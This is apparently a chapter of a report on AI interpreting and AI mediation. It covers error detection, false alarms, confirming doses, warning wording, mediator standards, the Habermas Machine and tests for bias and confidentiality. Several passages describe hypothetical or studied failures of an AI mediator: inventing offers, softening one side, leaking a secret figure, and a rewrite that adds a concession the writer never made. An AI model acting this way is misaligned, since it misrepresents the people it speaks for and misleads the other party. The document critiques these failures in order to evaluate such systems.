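Quality estimation uses a model to predict how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested how well language models detect critical errors in English-to-German translations. On a partly synthetic test in which half of the translations had a critical error, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.96 for finding them. On a test in which only 5.5% had one, it scored 0.52.

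GPT-4o-mini's score on the second test rose from 0.39 to 0.91 after the researchers trained it on about 170,000 labelled translations. But most of those translations came from the same source as the test. On another test, with subtler changes of meaning, the trained model scored only 0.65. A hospital shouldn't expect a score like 0.91 unless the developer has trained the checker on errors like those the hospital's interpreting system makes.

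Locating an error within a sentence is harder than rejecting the whole sentence. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic systems in a 2025 competition scored between 9% and 13% F1 at finding the wrong words, compared with 47% for human annotators. The human score shows that people also disagree about where an error begins and ends.

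Spoken translation adds recognition errors, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", which a checker that uses only the transcript may miss. In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) tested XCOMET, a text-based checker, and Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that can also process audio. XCOMET was better at finding translation errors and Qwen was better at finding speech-processing errors, so a developer has reason to use both types.

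XCOMET scored 38.7% F1 on translations from English into Czech. A person who marked the same translations twice, a month apart, scored 71.9% against their own earlier marks. On translations from English into Hebrew, XCOMET scored only 1.8% because it flagged almost nothing. A user who saw no warnings might have concluded that the Hebrew was excellent. The test covered only 32 minutes of translated audio from two events, so the exact scores matter less than the risk that a checker will miss errors in languages it handles badly.

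#### Disagreement between samples

A system can also translate the same sentence several times and compare the results. If two translations have "every six hours" and a third has "every four", something is probably wrong. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, but it misses any error that the model makes every time. The system also has to compare meanings, because two correct translations may use different words.

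Chopra and colleagues tried a related method, in which a checker judged each translation three times and the majority decided. On the test with few bad translations, this raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.43 to 0.44, but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.29 to 0.52. Repeating the check can remove the checker's random mistakes, but not those it makes because it lacks knowledge.

Several of these studies used models that are now well behind the best available. A current model may detect errors much better, but its developer should demonstrate this on live speech in each language the system offers.

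### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a long consultation contains 200 utterances and the system makes serious errors in two of them, a rate close to that of professional interpreters in clinics. Suppose also that an error detector catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of good renditions.

- It catches 80% of 2 errors, or 1.6 on average.
- It raises false alarms on 5% of 198 good renditions, or about 10.

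Only about one alarm in seven is real, because good renditions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The detector wrongly flags only a small percentage of the good ones, but those make up most of its alarms. The same detector looks far better on a test with a larger share of bad renditions.

| Share of renditions with a serious error | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
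| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A vendor that tests its detector on equal numbers of good and bad translations could truthfully report that 94% of its alarms are real. Buyers should ask how many false alarms it raises in an ordinary consultation.

Whether ten false alarms are acceptable depends on what they concern. When the detector raises an alarm, the probability that the utterance contains a serious error rises from 1% to 14%. That is far above the threshold for asking about a dose, but below the threshold for asking about small talk. A developer can therefore cut false alarms by running the detector only on utterances that contain critical information. If 40 of the 200 utterances do, and both serious errors are among them, the detector still catches 1.6 errors on average but raises only 1.9 false alarms.

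LingualAI delays each message by almost 10 seconds, so a false alarm would add almost 20 seconds of waiting for the question and its answer, and 11 or 12 false alarms would add nearly four minutes.

Needless alarms can also make people stop paying attention. A doctor who has answered nine needless questions may dismiss the tenth without reading it, which reduces *r*. With *L* = 100, the alarms in this example do more good than harm as long as people correct at least 7% of the errors that the detector catches. That is a low threshold, but a doctor who clicks "OK" automatically won't meet it. The system's logs should therefore record both the number of alarms and what people did after each one.

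### What to confirm every time

If the detector in the example raises no alarm, the probability of a serious error falls to about 0.2%, and there is little reason to confirm even a dose. Real detectors may be much worse at finding wrong doses. *MedRECT* (2025) tested 11 language models on finding errors in clinical texts. Accuracy in locating the sentence with a medication dosage error was as low as 12.5% in one set of results and 0% in another. These errors were medical mistakes, not mistranslations, which are easier to find when a checker can compare the translation with the original. But if a detector caught only 12.5% of wrong doses, the absence of an alarm would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.9%.

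For doses, a hospital can apply the rule without a detector. Unless it can show that the system gets fewer than 1.1% of doses wrong in a given language, the system should confirm every dose in that language. The same reasoning applies to other information that is easy to get wrong and dangerous to miss.

| Content | Possible error | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, frequency and duration | "Every four hours" instead of "every six" | Show the figures to both people, and have the patient say how much she will take and when. |
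| Drug names and allergies | A different drug with a similar name | Show the name or the packet, and ask what reaction the patient had. |
| Negations | "Take these together" instead of "don't take these together" | Offer two clear choices: take them together, or keep them apart. |
| Dates, times and sums of money | January 17 becomes 1:17 | Point to a calendar or write down the amount. |
| Left and right | The wrong knee | Have the patient point. |
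| Consent | The patient agrees without hearing a risk | The doctor asks her to explain the procedure and its main risks. |
| Pleas | "No contest" becomes "no competition" | The judge asks the defendant to explain what he is agreeing to. |

The system should confirm a negation only when it reverses an instruction or answers an important yes-or-no question, because people say "not" too often for it to confirm every one. It can save several items for one check before the patient leaves, provided nobody acts on them first.

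Different ways of confirming a message catch different errors. Asking the doctor "Did you say 50 milligrams?" checks whether the system heard her correctly, but not whether it told the patient the same thing. Asking the patient to repeat the instruction tests both, but the system has to interpret the patient's answer and may hide its own mistake in doing so. For example, a system that always confuses two drug names could give the patient the wrong name and then turn it back into the right one for the doctor. Written numbers, pictures and medicine packets avoid this problem because both people can look at the same thing.

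In court, the judge should decide which items to confirm and when. A system that stopped a cross-examination to confirm every date would give the witness repeated chances to reconsider.

### Which warnings help people who know one language

A warning is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version by Google Translate, to 65 English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians had to decide whether to give each translation to a patient and say how confident they were.

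The physicians first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimate of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate had turned the Chinese back into English. Three bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate and how much harm each could do.

The main score rewarded correct decisions and penalised wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence. It appears to be a percentage, so 100 would mean the physician was right every time with full confidence. Quality estimates raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

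But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. The table shows how many physicians correctly withheld the translation in these cases.

| Sentence | Harm of the mistranslation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and add a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
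| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Don't drink or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The quality estimator's mistakes help explain the difference. Nine of the 28 translations could have caused moderate or worse harm. The estimator rated two of these nine as keeping the full meaning and five as keeping most of it, and gave only two its lowest rating. A translation rated "retains most of the meaning" may still be missing the dose. A back-translation lets a physician see that the instruction has changed and use medical knowledge to judge whether the change matters.

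The physicians had more confidence in the quality estimates, rating them 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 for back-translation, even though the quality estimates missed more of the dangerous errors. A hospital that chose between the two tools by asking its staff would probably have picked the quality estimates.

Back-translation can also mislead, because a good Chinese sentence can come back as strange English. Physicians who saw back-translations were worse at judging the adequate translations. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 13 inadequate translations out of 28. Mehandru and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8% of Google's Chinese translations and 2% of its Spanish ones risked significant harm. With so few bad translations, needless rejections would make up a larger share of the errors.

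#### Questions, explanations and highlights

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) extended this research with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbour, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback. Half of the translations were safe.

One kind of feedback was a table of questions and answers. A language model wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the Spanish. For the penicillin patient's prescription, a question might be "How often should she take the tablets?" If the answers were "every six hours" and "every four hours", the reader would know that the dosing interval had been mistranslated.

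| Feedback | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Written explanation by an AI | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Error highlights were the only feedback that did not significantly improve people's decisions. They marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. The written explanations were persuasive even when they were wrong, which may be why they led more people to abandon a correct decision. The question table and back-translation both let people compare two pieces of English for themselves, and the difference between their results could be due to chance.

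With most kinds of feedback, people were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Researchers had also inserted the errors into correct translations, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

The question method comes from *AskQE* (2025), which compares it to the way physicians ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words. *Ouvia* (2026) uses a similar idea to evaluate spoken translation. It has a language model write questions about critical information, so that a person can check whether the translation preserved it.

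People in a live conversation don't have time to read a table after every sentence, so a system could ask and answer the questions in the background and alert the doctor only when the answers differ. The screen might show "You said: every 6 hours. The patient may have heard: every 4 hours." This check would miss errors that the questions don't cover, and it would sometimes report a difference that arose only in the back-translation.

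#### The patient has less to compare

Both experiments tested people who had the original text in their own language, but a patient listening to a doctor has only the rendition. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation is no use to her, because it produces text in the doctor's language. A system should therefore show each back-translation to the person who spoke, so that the doctor can check the English and the patient can check the Spanish, if she reads it comfortably.

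The patient, as the listener, has to rely on the figures on the screen, the packet in front of her and the doctor's request that she explain what she will do. Researchers still need to test which warnings help listeners most.

### Getting a system to ask

A developer can't assume that a capable model will ask questions when it should. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When they asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models the questions themselves, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models background passages made them ask even less often.

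The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and answering questions differs from interpreting. But the result suggests making the check a separate step. After each important utterance, the developer can have a model answer a direct question, such as whether the words have two meanings that would need different translations. The system can then use the rule to decide what to do next. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so developers would need to test this step for false alarms, as they would any other detector.

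*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which people gave instructions for arranging blocks. Participants rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, and the confusion sometimes surfaced later. A language model was able to ask which of two meanings the speaker intended. Offering both meanings is a good form for an interpreter's question because "Do you mean your son or your daughter?" is easier to answer than "Please clarify."

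### Wording a warning

Many products display a general notice that AI can make mistakes. A patient can't act on this, because it doesn't show which words to doubt. A score such as "Translation confidence: 71%" is little better. The physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study most wanted to know whether a translation was correct, where the error was and what kind of medical error it was. A patient also needs to know what to do next.

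If the system doubts a dose that it has just interpreted, it could say to the patient:

> This is the interpreting system. The dose you just heard may be wrong. Please do not use it. The doctor will now repeat how many tablets to take and how often. Please check that the numbers on the screen match.

In Spanish, this could be:

> Este es el sistema de interpretación. La dosis que acaba de oír puede estar equivocada. Por favor, no la use. El médico va a repetir cuántas pastillas debe tomar y cada cuánto tiempo. Por favor, compruebe que los números de la pantalla coincidan.

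At the same time, the doctor should hear, "The patient may have heard the wrong dose. Please repeat how many tablets to take and how often, and show her the numbers."

If the system has the correct translation, it should give both the wrong version and the correct one: "The interpreting system made a mistake. It said every four hours. The doctor said every six hours." A patient who hears only "every six hours" might think that the doctor has changed her mind, or that the instruction is for a different medicine.

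Developers should have professional translators prepare these messages in advance for every language, leaving gaps only for figures and names. Otherwise, the system would have to translate its own warning just when its translation is least reliable. Recorded audio would also help patients who can't read the screen.

Before using a warning, the hospital should play it to people who speak only the patient's language and ask what they would do. If they say they would take the tablets as first instructed, the hospital needs to rewrite the warning.

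## When the AI summarises, rephrases or negotiates

A mediator may be doing her job well when she leaves out an insult that an interpreter would be wrong to leave out. Mediators help people in a dispute reach their own agreement. They may summarise a long complaint, put an accusation in calmer words, withhold something they heard in private or propose terms that nobody has mentioned. An AI mediator is software that does any of these things. Reviewers can't grade it by counting interpreting errors, because most of a mediator's work would count as omission, addition or substitution.

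### What a mediator owes each side

Mediators have more freedom than interpreters over what they pass on, but their duties limit how they use it. The table's first two columns come from the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), published by the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. The third column gives examples of how software could fail.

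| Duty | What the mediator must do | How an AI mediator could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Leave each party free to make informed choices, and not undermine them to raise settlement rates | Its developer trains it to produce as many agreements as possible |
| Impartiality | Show no favouritism or prejudice, avoid seeming to, and withdraw if unable to be impartial | It softens one side's messages more than the other's |
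| Confidentiality | Pass on nothing from a private session, directly or indirectly, without consent | It proposes a figure that gives away one side's secret limit |
| Honesty | Never knowingly misrepresent an important fact | Its summary contains an offer that nobody made |
| Competence | Tell the parties if unable to do the job, and get help or withdraw | It carries on after misunderstanding the dispute |

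The honesty rule forbids only statements that the mediator knows are false. A program that invents an offer by mistake might not break the rule as written, but it misleads the party who relies on the offer just as badly.

Family disputes need extra care, because an abusive partner can use mediation to intimidate the other. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) require mediators to screen each party separately for domestic abuse before asking for consent to mediate, and to keep watching for it. Mediators must also tell the parties that they can refuse any proposal, including the mediator's. They should get everyone's informed consent before using technology, which the standards define to include large language models. In Britain, the Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells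 mediators to ask whether a tool creates safeguarding risks or could make them seem biased.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator designed to find common ground on political questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the mediator with more than 5,000 people in the UK. A typical group of five spent about 15 minutes on each question.

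1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. Under its voting rule, the Schulze method, a draft wins if it beats every other draft head to head, and near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
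5. The software repeats this process to produce several statements. The participants rank them, and the group's favourite goes back to everyone.
6. Each person privately criticises that statement. The system drafts revised versions, and the participants rank those too.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had instructions and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. This experiment also left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were longer, which raised their ratings, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly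 on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques helped. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The groups also ended less divided, with the majority's lead over the minority on a question growing by about eight percentage points. That lead didn't change among people who simply read one another's opinions.

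The researchers also measured how much weight each statement gave to the minority. They turned the opinions and statements into embeddings and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". A weight of 0 meant the statement matched the majority's average opinion, and a weight of 1 meant it matched the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. This measure shows which way a statement leaned, but not whether it kept the minority's reasons.

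A designer can change how the system treats minorities by changing the voting rule. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe options that range from weighing everyone equally to considering only the person who disagrees most. They see this as an advantage because anyone can inspect the rule. But someone still has to choose the rule, and under mediators' standards the parties should have a say.

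#### What critics replied

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people's role to writing opinions and rating statements in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this, suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement, even if they don't share every view in it.

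That defence works better for a political discussion than for a dispute. A system that searches for the draft with the most predicted support may favour vague wording, such as "reasonable contact with the children", because people on both sides can accept it. But separated parents need to know who collects the children on Friday, and at what time.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, points out in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the participants never dealt directly with one another, and that the researchers did not measure whether they came to trust or respect one another more. This matters far more to parents who will have to cooperate for years than to people arguing over a refund. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua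 Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg similarly argue in a letter to *Science* that people's trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of how its designers built it.

### Language models in disputes

An early system, *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023), shows how rewording can change a message. It used GPT-4 to suggest calmer versions of angry messages, and the writer could send the suggestion, edit it or send the original. In one example, a lender called the borrower "the worst friend ever" and added, "we are done!" GPT-4's version included the words "As friends, let's discuss this issue", which appealed to the friendship the lender had ended.

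A newer model than GPT-4 could make the same change if it had the same instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep the content while making the message less confrontational and more encouraging of a settlement. These aims conflict when the content is a refusal to settle.

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people as mediators in 50 invented disputes, each four messages long. Evaluators who didn't know which was which preferred the model's choice of strategy in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with nine ties, so they rated the model's choice as equal or better in 62% of cases. The model did better at writing the messages. Evaluators preferred its message in 60% of comparisons and the human's in 16%. Neither the human writers nor the evaluators had experience as mediators, and the disputes were scripts, so nobody could test whether a message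 helped to settle one.

#### A live dispute over a basketball shirt

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports on 164 text disputes about an online purchase. A human played the seller and GPT-4o played the angry buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had no mediator. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small GPT-5 model scored the need to intervene from one to ten after each message. If the score was above seven, the full model wrote a message.

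| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Suggested a trade-off, as a share of opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |

The differences in the rate of failed talks could easily be due to chance. But negative emotion in the sellers' messages, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators had no significant effect. Another language model produced these scores, and its ratings agreed moderately well with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness. A seller may also write more politely while remaining just as angry.

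When the two sides wanted different things, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to find better deals than pairs with a human mediator, though the difference in combined score fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued a refund, an apology and the removal of a bad review. In a real dispute, people might tell a mediator such things only in confidence. A mediator who proposes "a refund in exchange for removing the review" may reveal what one side cares about most.

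#### Private preparation

Mediators often talk to each party alone before the parties meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute between flatmates, 20 with an AI system and 18 with professional mediators. Both groups came away with more trust in the mediator and more confidence in a good outcome. The AI system was better at predicting what each student wanted.

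However, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the mediators'. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as more important afterwards, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a mediator rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. This suggests that the AI made people less flexible, though the groups were small and the study ended before any negotiation. An AI mediator that privately encourages both sides equally may still make agreement harder. The researchers then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask how the other person might see things, which cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

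#### A real conflict

Evidence from real conflicts is scarcer. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The process combined language models with repeated rounds of discussion and produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. The participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence about people who don't want to talk. But reporting agreement separately for each side is good practice, because an overall figure can hide one side's objections.

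### An angry message between separated parents

Suppose Marta writes in Spanish to her former husband Daniel, who reads only English, about their daughter:

> Otra vez llegaste dos horas tarde y Lucía lloró en la puerta. Siempre haces lo mismo. Si el viernes no estás aquí a las seis en punto, no te la llevas y se lo cuento todo al juez.

A faithful rendition would be:

> You were two hours late again, and Lucía cried at the door. You always do this. If you're not here at six on the dot on Friday, you're not taking her, and I'll tell the judge everything.

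A system with instructions to encourage a settlement might send this instead:

> Lucía finds it hard when plans change. Could we aim for around six on Friday? I'd like us to find a routine that works for everyone.

A more careful mediator could summarise the message in its own voice:

> This is the mediation system, summarising a message from Marta. She says that you were two hours late, that this has happened before, and that Lucía cried at the door. She wants you there at exactly six on Friday. She says that if you aren't, she won't let you take Lucía and will tell the judge.

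| What Marta wrote | Faithful rendition | Friendly rewrite | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was two hours late, again | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Lucía cried at the door | Kept | Blurred | Kept |
| "You always do this" | Kept | Lost | Weakened to "has happened before" |
| Six o'clock exactly | Kept | Changed to "around six" | Kept |
| The ultimatum | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Her anger | Kept | Lost | Mostly lost |
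| Anything she didn't write | Nothing | A wish to agree a new routine | Nothing |

The faithful rendition keeps everything Marta said, but it may not get her a useful reply, because Daniel could dispute "always" and never mention Friday. The friendly rewrite is more dangerous because it adds a concession Marta never made. If Daniel arrives at 6.20, he will think he has kept to the arrangement, and Marta will think he has broken it.

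The summary also keeps the ultimatum, which may be unwise for Marta because refusing to hand over a child can breach a court order. A mediator could privately ask her whether she wants to keep it and suggest she talk to a lawyer first, but the decision is hers. If either parent threatened violence, the system should not reword the message. It should save the original and bring in a human mediator, because softening the threat would hide the danger from the other parent and the evidence from a court.

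### Which interpreting rules still apply

The rule that an interpreter must pass on everything does not suit mediation, because a mediator must sometimes keep things confidential. The rule can instead be that the speaker must approve what the system passes on and what it leaves out. For example, the system may drop Marta's ultimatum only if she decides to drop it.

The interpreter's practice of disclosure applies almost unchanged to AI mediators. An interpreter says when she is speaking for herself, and an AI mediator should likewise label its summaries and proposals as its own. Both parents should also know from the start that the system offers to reword messages. Otherwise Daniel might take Marta's new politeness as a sign that she is ready to concede.

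Marta should always be able to compare what she wrote with what Daniel will receive. Once she has sent a message, Daniel should be able to read a faithful rendition of it next to any summary. But if she revised a draft before sending it, the earlier version is private.

When the parties speak different languages, the system should first suggest a calmer version in Spanish, which Marta can read and approve, and then interpret the approved version faithfully into English. If it summarises and translates in one step, Marta can't check the result, and a reviewer can't tell whether "around six" was a translation error or an attempt to avoid conflict.

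Equal treatment means giving both sides the same tools, the same chance to correct a summary and the same threshold for stepping in. The AI may still change one side's words more than the other's, because one side may have written nothing that needs toning down.

### Measures for an AI mediator

**Does each party recognise its own position?** Before sending a summary, the system can ask the person it describes to accept, change or reject it. In *ASIDE* (2026), people reviewed an AI's inferences about their own conflicts. They accepted 92 of 142, changed 42 and rejected eight, so more than a third needed correcting. One participant complained that the tone "came out heavier than what we actually said", an error that could inflame a dispute.

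Evaluators should report the acceptance rate for each side. If mothers accept 95% of summaries and fathers 55%, the average of 75% hides the gap. People may also approve a bad summary because they are tired, so evaluators should plant errors in rehearsals with volunteers and count how many the volunteers miss.

Another AI model is a poor substitute for asking the parties whether a summary represents their views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a public question and rated how well an AI summary of other people's opinions captured their own. General-purpose models rated the same summaries, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' (below 0.4). The researchers then trained a specialised model to do the rating and used it to test 18 models that write summaries, which tended to under-represent minority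 views.

**Does the system invent concessions?** Reviewers should trace every offer, admission, demand and condition in a summary to something the party concerned said. Any without a source is an invention. Reviewers should also compare each party's own words with the summary and list any demands and conditions the system dropped without that party's approval. As with interpreting errors, if about 300 independent summaries contain no inventions, reviewers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's summaries contain one.

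**Does it soften one side more than the other?** Reviewers can rate the force of each message from 0 to 10 before and after rewording, without knowing who wrote it. Suppose mothers' messages fall from 8 to 4 on average and fathers' from 8 to 6. The mothers have lost two points more than the fathers:

(8 − 4) − (8 − 6) = 2

This gap could reflect a difference in what they wrote. To check, evaluators can give the system the same message twice, once as the mother's and once as the father's, and compare the results. They should also swap the order in which the two sides appear. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that language models make uneven use of long texts, so a speaker may get less space in a summary because of when he spoke.

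Evaluators can test whether an AI mediator leaks secrets by staging a rent dispute in which the landlord asks for $1,000 but privately tells the system that he would take $800. They then run the same dispute many times without the secret. If the system's first proposal to the tenant is lower when it has been given the secret, it is passing on confidential information, even if it never mentions the figure.

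**Who gains from the agreements?** A high settlement rate may mean only that the system wears people down until they agree. Evaluators should score each side's outcome by that side's own priorities, as Hale and Gratch did. If a new version of the system moves the typical result from 50 points each to 90 and 20, the total rises from 100 to 110, but one side's score falls by more than half. Evaluators should also ask both parties, a week after the agreement, whether they would still sign.

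## Deciding who interprets: a human, an AI or both

An AI interpreter can take the place of a certified interpreter, a patient's daughter, a long wait or nobody at all. A hospital could sensibly reject a system as a replacement for certified interpreters but use the same system when patients would otherwise have no interpreter. It therefore has to find out who interprets now, at each hour and in each language, because practice often falls short of policy.

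### What the AI would replace

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, describes patchy services for them. It cites a study in which 35% of hospitals offered no language services. In areas with great need, about one in four hospitals offered none. The data are from 2013, so they are only a rough guide to the present.

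Doctors also do without interpreters who are available. In another study that the Commission cites, trainee doctors weighed the delay of getting an interpreter against what they expected to learn, and one admitted, "I often can hobble by without one." A children's clinician described occasional waits of 15 or 20 minutes. Some staff use Google Translate instead of phone interpreters because they have to dial, enter a code and wait to reach one. At one ultrasound appointment, the front desk gave a Mandarin speaker a note telling her to "come back with a translator". She returned weeks later with her daughter, who had little skill in medical interpreting.

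Interpreters for rare languages are even harder to find. One expert told the Commission that companies offer phone or video interpreting around the clock in more than 350 languages. But the head of language services at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, struggles to find interpreters for Quechua, Fulani and Uzbek, and at certain times even for Hebrew. A likely explanation, from Haynes, is that companies count a language if they have any interpreter for it, however rarely that person is free. A hospital should ask each company how long callers waited at 3 a.m. for interpreters in the languages its patients speak.

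| Without AI, the patient gets | Case for using AI | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A professional, promptly | Lower cost | The AI has to match a professional in that language. |
| A relative | Privacy, and possibly fewer errors | A relative may notice confusion that software misses. |
| A professional, after a wait | Treatment can start sooner | Staff may stop calling the professional. |
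| No interpreter | Some communication | People may act on a wrong rendition that sounds right. |

The evidence on replacing professionals is mixed. Google's app did much worse than trained interpreters, while LingualAI came close to certified interpreters at conveying meaning. Haynes lists a peer-reviewed study with Johns Hopkins Medicine in which Opalite's system produced better translations than certified medical interpreters. A hospital therefore needs to run its own test in each language.

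An AI system doesn't have to be as accurate to be worth using when the alternative is a relative, since ad hoc interpreters got more than half of the units wrong in Nápoles and colleagues' recordings. Patients may also hide things from a son or daughter, and the Commission heard evidence that children who interpret for their parents miss school and face a higher risk of depressive symptoms.

Some patients wouldn't need interpreting if they could see a doctor who speaks their language. In a survey that the Commission cites, 61% of patients who had at least half of their visits with such doctors felt very comfortable asking questions, compared with 43% of those who had fewer. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a hospital should still find out which of its doctors speak its patients' languages before it buys translation software.

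### Sorting conversations by stakes

Whether a human, an AI or both should interpret depends on how much harm an error could do and how heavily people rely on the AI's translation. A visitor who asks the way to radiology relies on it completely, but a mistake only adds a few minutes' walk. A doctor asking about allergies relies on it less if she also has the patient's records. Errors are more likely with complex speech and poorly supported languages, and more harmful when they affect a decision that nobody can reverse.

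Haynes proposes a hypothetical framework with three tiers:

- **Human interpreter:** consent to surgery, end-of-life discussions, mental health visits, new cancer diagnoses and emergency care for conditions such as stroke.
- **AI with human review:** discharge instructions, preparation for procedures and routine follow-up visits.
- **AI alone:** scheduling, directions, non-urgent messages from patients and public outreach.

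This is a sensible start, but some of the examples may be in the wrong category. Nobody can review a follow-up visit while it is happening. For live conversation, Haynes suggests that the clinician should have ready access to a human interpreter, but that helps only if the clinician realises she needs one. Non-urgent messages are a problem because someone has to understand a message before deciding that it isn't urgent. For example, a patient who writes "my chest feels tight again" may have a heart condition.

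Public outreach can spread one mistake to thousands of people. In 2021, the Virginia health department's website said the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required", and machine translation turned this into the Spanish for "not necessary", according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. Haynes would have a person check such material before it goes out, and the label "AI alone" understates the importance of that check.

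Emergencies need an exception for delay. Putting them in the human tier doesn't produce an interpreter, so staff have to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of extra errors. Suppose that a qualified interpreter will arrive in *w* minutes and that each minute of delay does *d* units of harm. Before then, the AI is likely to make *E* more serious errors than the interpreter would, each doing *L* units of harm. When the interpreter arrives, she rechecks what people said, but a share *q* of the errors survives or has already done its damage. Starting with the AI is better when

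***dw* > *qEL***

Suppose the wait is 20 minutes, during which the team and patient would exchange 20 utterances. If the AI makes five serious errors per 100 utterances and an interpreter makes one, *E* is 0.8. With *L* at 100 and *q* at one in four, the extra errors do 20 units of harm, so the AI is worth using if each minute of delay does more than 1 unit. Delay may well do that much harm in a suspected stroke. A planned operation is different, because waiting does little harm and nobody can correct an error once the surgeon has operated. If *q* rises to 1, each minute of delay would have to do more than 4 units of harm to justify using the AI.

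The numbers are illustrative, but the rule shows what a hospital can change. The hospital can shorten the wait by hiring another phone service and reduce *q* by making sure the interpreter rechecks the earlier answers.

### Four conversations

| Conversation | Harm from an error | Chance to correct it | Who should interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a visit | Usually low | Good, before the visit | AI |
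| Night-time emergency in a rare language | High | Some, when an interpreter arrives | Anyone usable at first, then a professional |
| Consent to planned surgery | High | None after the operation | A professional |
| Guilty plea | High | Poor after the judge accepts it | A qualified court interpreter |

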